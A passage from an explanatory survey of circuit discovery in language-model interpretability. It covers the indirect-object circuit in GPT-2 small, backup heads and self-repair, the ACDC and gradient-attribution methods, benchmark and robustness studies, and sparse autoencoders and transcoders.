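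| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that a name has appeared before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Give the induction heads information about the preceding word |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry that information to the end of the sentence. There it changes what the name movers respond to, so they attend mostly to "Mary".

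Wang and colleagues tested several of these roles separately. To check that name movers copy names, they calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position. When they patched in outputs with both signals reversed, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model scored "John" above "Mary" by almost as much as it had scored "Mary" above "John". Reversing only the position signal brought the difference to −0.99. This is good evidence for the account of these four heads, because the output moved in the predicted direction and the patching didn't merely break the model.

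The complete circuit did less well. With every other head set to its average activation, it recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues then tested completeness, which is whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same heads. For any set of heads K inside the circuit, the test compares two logit differences:

incompleteness = | circuit without K − full model without K |

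The gap was small when the researchers chose K at random or removed a whole group of heads, but it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, when they searched for the most damaging K. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. That was closer than the 26-head circuit came, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the simpler one. The simpler circuit was less complete than the 26-head circuit when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups, but the two did about equally badly when they searched for the most damaging K.

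The account also led to a successful prediction about the intact model. If the model depends on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while adding a similar sentence that mentioned John lowered it slightly. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could have found this weakness without knowing about the circuit.

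The 26 heads make up 18 per cent of the model's 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues report 1.1 per cent because they count each head separately at every position in the text. They also left the MLP blocks running. Removing all the MLP blocks after the first destroys the model's ability to do the task, so the circuit describes only the attention heads' contribution.

### Backup heads and self-repair

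Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, although Wang and colleagues had expected the model to fail. Other heads had begun writing the right name. They called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers", and describe the cut-off as arbitrary. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

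Researchers now call this self-repair. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) when they knocked out whole attention layers in a model that was recalling facts. They asked whether an answer should be attributed to the layer that produces it in the intact model or to the parts that take over when that layer is gone.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text by removing one attention head at a time from models of several families and sizes. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit. If nothing else changed, removing it would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such compensation for many late heads, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next,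 and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some of the compensation, possibly 30 per cent, came from a rescaling step that researchers often ignore. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division leaves the remaining contributions slightly larger. Rushing and Nanda traced more of the compensation to a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the output of earlier components. They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

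Two studies from 2026 re-examined the backup heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name movers under their own test conditions, and the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups had been making up for some of the loss.

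This causes trouble for any method that ranks parts by their importance in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that no such ranking can separate a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant part. In GPT-2 small, the best standard score they tried ranked a backup head above another head 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The figure rose to 94 per cent when they ranked heads by how much more damage removing each one did with the name movers removed. Removing other sets of three heads in place of the name movers did similar damage but didn't reveal the backups.

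Their method works only if the researcher already knows the main route. Its results suggest that the 2022 list of backups was not quite the best one. The documented circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the full model's by 0.30, compared with 0.24 for a circuit with eight heads chosen by the new method. Given the uncertainty in both figures, this is a modest improvement. For other behaviours, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

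A rival account disputes that the backups are dormant at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many parts constantly push against the model's answer, and that removing the source of the answer just weakens this push. They tested the idea mainly on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Instead of deleting the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, they varied the strength of the neurons' signal, λ, from +1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then fitted a straight line to each later part's contribution:

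contribution = baseline + γ × λ

As the signal fades, the contribution of a part that switches on only in an emergency should stay flat and then jump. A part with a constant negative γ opposes the answer when the signal is at normal strength and gradually stops opposing it as the signal weakens. Of 81 neurons and similar units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

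The two accounts may be partly compatible. Gong and colleagues' backups already contributed a little before the ablation, and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed, which fits a gradual response better than a switch. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, researchers could measure much of a model's self-repair before removing anything. But their main evidence comes from one kind of question with a one-word answer, and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small didn't fit their account.

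### Searching connection by connection

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a program that automates the search for connections. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the size of the parts, and has to work out afterwards what each part does.

1. Start with the whole model and save its activations on a set of corrupted prompts.
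2. Go to the output and take one of the connections that lead into it. Replace what that connection carries with its value from the corrupted run.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, delete the connection for good.
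4. Repeat for every connection into that part, then move to the part before it, until the search reaches the input.

With a threshold of 0.01, for example, ACDC would delete a connection that raised the divergence from 0.100 to 0.104 and keep one that raised it to 0.130. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours that other researchers had already traced by hand. One was completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections. The earlier researchers had found all 68, which covered all five types of component in their circuit. In the indirect object task, every head ACDC returned was among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. These tests measure agreement with human researchers, whose circuits may be incomplete. The results also depended heavily on the choice of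 corrupted prompts and measure of success, a problem that affects circuit methods generally.

ACDC is slow because it reruns the model for every connection it tests. Larger models take longer to run and have many more connections, since each part can take input from every earlier part.

### Estimating the effects with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate runs by estimating the effect of each patch from gradients. Li and Subramani give the score of a part as

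EAP score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient at the clean input

where the gradient is of some measure of success, such as the log-probability of the right answer. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives the gradient for every part at once.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from the clean activation to the corrupted one. It fails when an activation matters but a small change to it doesn't change the output. For example, suppose the output equals the activation up to 1 and then stays at 1. If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, patching would lower the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the EAP score is also zero.

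EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. If z and z′ are the vectors that represent the clean and corrupted prompts at the start of the model, and a is the activation of the part, then

EAP-IG score = (a(z′) − a(z)) · (1/m) × the sum, for k = 0 to m − 1, of the gradient at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

Li and Subramani use five points (m = 5). If the activation in the example rises steadily along the path, its values at these points are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so the average gradient is 0.4. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives −1.2, close to the true effect of −1.

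Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the activation difference but changes how the backward pass calculates the gradient. It treats attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants, and it replaces the slope of a curved function with the function's output divided by its input. In the example, that ratio is 1/3 at the clean activation, and multiplying it by the activation difference of −3 gives exactly −1. Real models apply many such functions one after another, so RelP is still an approximation in those models.

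| Method | Cost for each pair of prompts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One run per connection tested, up to 32,000 in GPT-2 small | Too slow for large models |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Misses parts where the gradient is flat |
| EAP-IG | Five backward passes, with the forward passes they need | Still an estimate, at about five times EAP's gradient cost |
| RelP | Two forward passes and one modified backward pass | Depends on the choice of replacement rules |

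ACDC is the only one of the four methods that needs more compute as the number of connections grows. The other three score all the parts at once, so researchers can use them on thousands of prompts in models with billions of parameters. None of them solves the problem of backup heads. In Gong and colleagues' test, EAP-IG ranked a backup above another head only 58 per cent of the time.

### How the methods compare on the MIB benchmark

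Papers on new methods often use their own tasks and scores, which makes the methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with four kinds of task: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, questions about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and school science questions. The ordinary models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. GPT-2 small, which is used in much circuit research, answers 92 per cent of the indirect object prompts correctly but at most 10 per cent in any other task.

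MIB scores a method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, so that a lucky choice of size can't decide the result. At each size it calculates

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference and the empty circuit is the model with every part ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. One score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The other, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. The negative name movers show why there are two. Leaving them out can make a circuit better than the full model at choosing "Mary", which improves CPR but worsens CMD, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

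In the 2025 results, the best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, such as EAP and EAP-IG, and mask optimisation, which trains an on/off switch for each part of the model. The benchmark's public leaderboard accepts new methods and tests them on hidden examples, including names that don't appear in the public data. A high rank shows that a method finds small, faithful circuits, but not that those circuits are unique or specific to one task.

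### Consistency and specificity in six tasks

Li and Subramani applied their tests of consistency, necessity and specificity to six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect objects, the colour questions, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. The five main models were the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, each with and without instruction training, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

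For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every part with EAP-IG or RelP and took the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit, S, consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, which they call components, and again with single MLP neurons. Then they zeroed circuits and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Written as formulas, with reuse measuring consistency, the three tests are:

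- Reuse = the average, over all examples, of (parts of the example's circuit that are in S) / (all parts of the example's circuit)
- Necessity = (accuracy without a matched random set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model
- Specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed − average accuracy lost on that task when each of the other five tasks' circuits is removed

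| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of components recur reliably but are barely specific to the task the model is doing. Under EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit harmed performance on a task nearly as much as removing the task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons are more task-specific, since removing one harms its own task far more than others, but the neurons that recur make up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit. Almost no neurons appear in the circuits of at least 85 per cent of examples.

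The component circuits are unspecific because they largely overlap. Under EAP-IG, the average Jaccard overlap between two different tasks' circuits was 0.56. In Llama 3.2, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. One of these heads mostly attended to the marker that begins every text, while another attended to digits in addition problems and to names in the indirect object task. The shared components look like general-purpose parts that many tasks need.

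The size of the parts may explain some of this result. Gemma 2 has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, so a circuit of the top 10 per cent contains about 24 components. More than 93 per cent of the parts in its EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. The circuit for almost any task therefore included nearly all the MLP blocks, and circuits for different tasks could not differ much. RelP chose more attention heads and found somewhat more specific circuits, but most of those were little more necessary than random sets of the same size. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, which was lower than the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

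Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits into the parts they shared and the parts exclusive to one task. Usually the shared parts mattered most, and removing the exclusive parts harmed other tasks as much as their own. The addition task was an exception. Removing its exclusive parts lowered accuracy by 95 per cent on addition, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks. Removing the neuron circuit for the indirect object task, by contrast, left accuracy unchanged. That circuit can't contain attention heads, which carry out most of the known steps of the task in GPT-2 small, so removing it may have left the important parts intact.

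The main contrast held in several checks, including one where the researchers set parts to their average activation instead of zero. Circuits built from learned features in Gemma 2 also behaved much like circuits of neurons. The neuron circuits became less specific as they grew. With the top 30 per cent of neurons instead of the top 10, the gap fell to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and 14.8 under RelP. The study covers only short questions with short answers and models of up to 4 billion parameters, and larger models might separate their tasks better or worse.

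### Consequences for targeted changes

Deleting the components in an ability's circuit would be a poor way to remove that ability alone, because the same MLP blocks support unrelated abilities. Deleting the recurring neurons would be more selective. These neurons have a large effect for their number, since removing them eliminated about half of the model's accuracy beyond the damage from removing a random set. But on average much of the ability remained, and in the indirect object task all of it did.

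Li and Subramani suggest that edits to whole weight matrices may have side effects for the same reason. Their experiments don't settle this, because zeroing an MLP block removes everything it does, whereas an edit can change its response to a narrow range of inputs and barely affect the rest. They also note that their results apply less directly to methods that shift activations in one direction instead of altering whole components.

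A backup may take over only after the edit, so the developer would also have to search the edited model, as Wang and colleagues did after knocking out the name movers.

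## Whether different settings and prompts give the same circuit

Anyone looking for a circuit has to choose, among other things, a discovery method, a set of prompts, a way to ablate the rest of the model and how large a circuit to accept. Each choice usually has several reasonable options. If the resulting circuit depends heavily on which options are chosen, it reflects the analyst's choices as well as the model.

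In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate the model, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform. For example, if researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with those from a similar sentence about other people, the circuit only has to supply the right name. If they set those outside activations to zero, the circuit also has to do everything else the sentence requires.

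Makou and colleagues later measured how a circuit's accuracy depends on which connections researchers keep when testing it. Some researchers keep only the connections that a program selected, while others keep every outgoing connection of any part with at least one selected connection. The second method raised the accuracy of one set of connections by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

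### One task analysed 15,840 ways

Miller and colleagues also released a library of discovery and ablation methods. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) used this library to test whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Mahale listed options for seven choices, all taken from published implementations, and ran the combinations. Mahale preregistered the analysis plan and the thresholds for success before the main run.

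The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one discovery method crashed every time because of an error in the library, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the cut-off, so only 7,561 produced a result. Almost every combination scored on comprehensiveness, which is based on the damage from removing the circuit, produced a result, while 78 per cent of those scored on sufficiency did not. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for about half of the results instead of the planned quarter.

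The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. Two random circuits of the median size, 200 connections, would share about 0.3 per cent, so the overlap was much higher than chance, but the methods still mostly selected different connections.

Mahale then used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement about whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements. If N is the number of analyses and n the number that give a particular statement, then

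flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all statements) / (N(N − 1))

If six out of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late ones, the flip rate (the share of pairs of analyses that disagree) is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53 per cent.

In the real data it was 73.2 per cent. The most common finding, in 41.1 per cent of the results, was that the circuit was distributed and mainly in the early layers. The second most common, in 28.5 per cent, was that it was sparse and mainly in the late layers. These findings contradict each other, although they describe the same model doing the same task.

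Agreeing on any one choice would not have solved the problem:

| Choice that all analysts make the same way | Options | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Score used to evaluate the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery method | 6 | 70.2% |
| Cut-off for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

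Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and reduced the statement to the layers involved, the flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent, still above the plan's 20 per cent threshold. The largest circuits, those with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, all led to the same statement, which lowered the average.

### Comparison with random circuits

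To test whether the circuits carried any information, Mahale replaced each one with a random set of connections of the same size and repeated this 1,000 times. The random sets had a flip rate of 67.7 per cent, which is lower than that of the real circuits, at least partly because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small and so always produces the same statement.

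When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the order reversed, with a flip rate of 27.5 per cent for the real circuits and 42.3 per cent for the random ones. The real circuits' advantage came from the small ones. With ten connections, their flip rate was 45 per cent, against 73 per cent for random circuits, presumably because discovery methods keep returning to certain layers while random draws scatter across the model. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, the random circuits were more stable, but only because so many of them touched nearly every part of the model. Circuit discovery does find something about the model, but not enough for analysts to agree on where the behaviour comes from.

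### A test for regulatory documents

Mahale chose this form of statement because of the European Union's AI Act. For high-risk systems, the Act requires technical documentation covering "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. Neither provision requires a circuit, but a company might offer one as evidence.

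Mahale proposes that a company should be able to file such a statement only if enough of the defensible analyses support it:

share of analyses that give the most common statement ≥ 1 − tolerance

The share has to reach 95, 90 or 80 per cent for tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent respectively, but it was only 41.1 per cent. The simplest statement for a person affected by a decision had only two possible versions, and its share of 72.9 per cent was still below all three thresholds.

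This rule spares the regulator from having to decide which analysis is right. However, the company has to declare which analyses count as defensible, and it could pass easily by declaring a narrow range. Passing would also show only that the analyses agree, and they could all share the same error.

The results cover one task in one small model from 2019. Mahale had registered a second test, on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

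### Whether different circuits do the same thing

A small overlap would matter less if the circuits performed the same computation through different connections. Makou and colleagues found evidence of this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They used ACDC to find 75 circuits, varying only how common the words were. In the largest model, circuits for different word frequencies shared an average of 37 per cent of their connections, compared with 39 per cent for repeated runs at the same frequency.

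They then tested whether the connections found for only one frequency group had a particular effect on that group's words. In the largest model, adding these connections to the ones common to all groups raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the group's own words and by 73 points on other words. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. They also swapped activations between prompts with rare and common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same group.

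To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. The circuits for the two rules shared 21 per cent of their connections, and connections found for one rule did not help with the other.

Mahale measured functional sameness differently, by checking whether two circuits got the same individual prompts right. They agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

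kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two circuits are each right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82 per cent of prompts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 82 per cent therefore gives a kappa of 0. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and Mahale concluded that they were not interchangeable.

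But kappa doesn't settle the question. Makou and colleagues found that, for their own circuits in the four larger models, kappa was near zero between circuits from the same frequency group, even though raw agreement across all pairs was 78 to 93 per cent. By this measure, two runs of the same method on the same kind of prompt would also count as unrelated. When circuits are nearly always right, kappa depends on a few mistakes, which may be largely random.

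Many of Mahale's circuits also barely worked. A third of them had only ten connections, and accuracy at that end of the range was about 51 per cent, no better than guessing between two names. Two circuits that are only guessing won't agree beyond chance. The discovery methods may be partly responsible, because they score each connection separately and keep the highest-scoring ones, which can leave a set that doesn't join up. Makou and colleagues tested one such method, EAP-IG, at the same circuit sizes as ACDC. In the four larger models, its circuits recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC's.

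The two findings are therefore compatible. Circuits from one method can be interchangeable when they work well, even though the full range of published methods produces contradictory statements. Running Makou and colleagues' transfer tests on Mahale's more accurate circuits would resolve much of the dispute.

### Searching for a different circuit on purpose

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits with little in common. Their program trains an on/off switch for each connection and adds a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. For the indirect object task in GPT-2, it found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The two shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the connections found in either circuit, which is close to what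 chance would produce.

Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with just three connections. The program could still find a good circuit after they ruled out any one of the three. They argue that these alternative circuits are part of the model's normal operation, unlike backup heads that take over after damage.

The evidence for that last claim is weaker. Jacob Drori's objection to the circuits in sparse models applies here too, since training the switches may produce a circuit that the intact model doesn't use. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, although more than 90 per cent of the second circuit's connections remained. The second circuit may need the 96 connections it shared with the first, or the model's other remaining connections may interfere with it. Either way, a circuit that works alone may not be able to take over when the other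 is removed.

### Every subset of 12 neurons

A researcher can test every combination of neurons in a small enough group. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) did this in response to an example from the interpretability company Goodfire. The 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3 had correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. After Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 24 per cent. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 91 per cent. This comparison shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether a different group would have the same effect.

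Yavuz studied groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, not Goodfire's neurons. Each neuron can be changed or left alone, which gives 2^12 = 4,096 combinations, and Yavuz measured them all.

In the first experiment, a 600-million-parameter version of Qwen3 answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons with large effects on the margin, the logit difference between the two options. Setting all 12 to zero lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the effects of zeroing each neuron alone. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also lowered the margin on rephrased questions, and lowered it by 24 per cent on ten new questions.

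When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the margin changed by 1 per cent or less. The activations were almost the same whatever the question, so zeroing them removed a steady signal that the model needed, not information about Paris. The earlier results would usually count as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals, but comparing them with random neurons could not show that their activations barely varied between questions.

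The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz gave the model only the first step, a question about who the main character is, and copied the activations of 12 neurons from that run into the run on the full question. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

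The whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, Yavuz found two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change the answer. This was more common when the model's original preference was weak, occurring in 13 of 15 cases with an original margin below 4 logits and 4 of 13 with a larger margin. However, Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the data.

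The effects carried over to other wordings of the same question but only weakly to other questions. On its own question, the median group of neurons lowered the margin by 152 to 189 per cent, depending on the model. A drop of more than 100 per cent changes the preferred answer. On other two-step questions, the same neurons lowered the margin by 9 to 18 per cent, so these groups don't seem to be a general mechanism for two-step reasoning. Copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question still lowered the margin by 85 to 92 per cent, which shows that the groups don't carry only the intermediate answer and that part of the effect is disruption.

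Yavuz used small models and considered only 12 preselected neurons at the last position in the prompt, so there may be further alternatives elsewhere.

### Different prompts for the same task

Discovery programs usually average their scores over all the prompts in a dataset and return one circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the prompts rely on different mechanisms. They found one circuit in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for addition and another for remembering which object is in which box. Neither circuit worked on the other task. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition.

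They then mixed the two kinds of prompt in equal numbers, and the program returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. These scores were at least as high as those of the separate circuits. About 98 per cent of the new circuit's connections came from one or both of those circuits. A high faithfulness score is therefore not evidence that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

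The same problem can arise within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing active sentences to passive ones, adding a third person or replacing names with letters. They made 136 comparisons between variants across three models:

- In 43, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant.
- In 86, only one of the two circuits did.
- In 7, neither did.

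When only one of two circuits transfers, it may contain the other's mechanism and more, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 on recalling the eighth object.

Makou and colleagues' result does not extend to every change of prompt. Replacing common words with rare ones left the computation unchanged, but changing a prompt's structure sometimes altered it. Rai and colleagues' results do support the warning against judging circuits by their overlap, because the median overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred in both directions (54 per cent) as for pairs that transferred in only one (55 per cent).

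Their proposed remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, sorts the prompts before looking for circuits. In the version they tested, a program scores every connection on each prompt, a standard clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar scores, and a discovery method finds a circuit for each group. This completely separated prompts from different tasks. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, and in four of those pairs the new circuits clearly specialised in different variants. Random grouping produced a visible split in two of the seven pairs.

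For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. To sort variants of one task, the researchers also had to tell the algorithm how many groups to make, a number they would not normally know. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms.

### A guarantee against small changes in the data

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem that adding, removing or replacing a few examples can change the circuit. Its procedure works with any discovery method.

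1. Delete each example with probability p, and run the discovery method on those that remain. Do this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
2. For each part or connection, calculate the share of runs that included it.
3. Keep it if that share is above a threshold τ, such as 95 per cent, and reject it if the share is below 1 − τ. Otherwise abstain, which leaves it out of the circuit without a guarantee.

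They prove that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, every decision to keep or reject something will stay the same after any r edits to the dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

In the image experiments, the default values were p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula then gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. Covering more edits requires deleting more examples. Raising p to 0.99 with the same τ extends the guarantee to 59 edits, but each run then uses only about 1 per cent of the data, which is practical only for a large dataset.

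Removing the unstable connections also made the circuits smaller. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit needed 12.9 per cent of the model's connections to reach full accuracy, while the circuit from the ordinary method, EAP-IG, needed 30 per cent. On unfamiliar prompts from a harder version of the task, the certified circuit was right 91 per cent of the time, and an ordinary circuit of almost the same size was right 85 per cent of the time.

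The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the ablation, the scoring rule or the discovery method. An analyst who chose differently could find a different circuit and certify it too. In Mahale's grid, using the same random sample of prompts lowered the flip rate by only 0.09 percentage points, so the guarantee addresses one of the smaller sources of disagreement there. It also covers only a fixed number of edits, so it doesn't extend to changing all the sentences from active to passive.

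Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of the model's behaviour. A circuit that is stable under small edits may still contain more than one mechanism. For example, a dataset that mixed addition with questions about boxes could produce a certified circuit that combined the mechanisms for both tasks.

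## Surveys of neurons and features in large models

A list of the neurons in a circuit explains little unless someone can work out what each neuron does. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so from about 2023 most researchers stopped trying to label them and instead trained a second network to split a model's activations into features that were easier to label. In late 2026 several groups returned to neurons and argued that researchers had given up on them too soon. Researchers using either approach want to describe most of what a large model computes, not only the parts behind one chosen task.

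### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads the activations at one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. Call this vector h. An encoder converts h into a much longer list of numbers, z, in which nearly every entry is zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = max(0, W_in · h + b)

rebuilt h = W_out · z

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_out is that feature's direction. If h has 4,000 entries and the dictionary is eight times as wide, there are 32,000 features, of which perhaps 50 are active on any one token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

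loss = (squared distance between h and rebuilt h) + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The squared distance penalises inaccuracy, the sum penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. After training, researchers collect the passages on which a feature is most active and use them to label it, often with the help of a language model.

The penalty makes the description understate features and omit weak ones. Suppose λ is 1 and h contains 3 units of some feature. Setting z to 3 rebuilds h perfectly, at a loss of 3. Setting z to 2.5 gives a loss of 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, so training settles on the lower, less accurate value. If h contains only 0.4 units of the feature, the loss is lowest when z is 0, so the description omits the feature.

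*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls the understated values shrinkage and describes several designs that avoid it. A Top-k autoencoder, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z, where k is commonly between 32 and 150. The survey also reports that better reconstruction doesn't reliably make the features more useful in practice.

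### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model but not how the model computed them. A transcoder comes closer to describing the computation, because it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer test model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest Haiku transcoder had 30 million features.

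An attribution graph maps how these features influenced one another, and the output, on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows.

1. Run the model on the prompt. Save its attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each earlier position) and its rescaling factors, and hold both fixed from then on.
2. Replace every MLP block with the transcoder's features. Add an error term at each point to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one.
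3. For each pair of active features, multiply the activation of the earlier one by the weight that connects it to the later one. This is the direct effect of one on the other.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little to the output.

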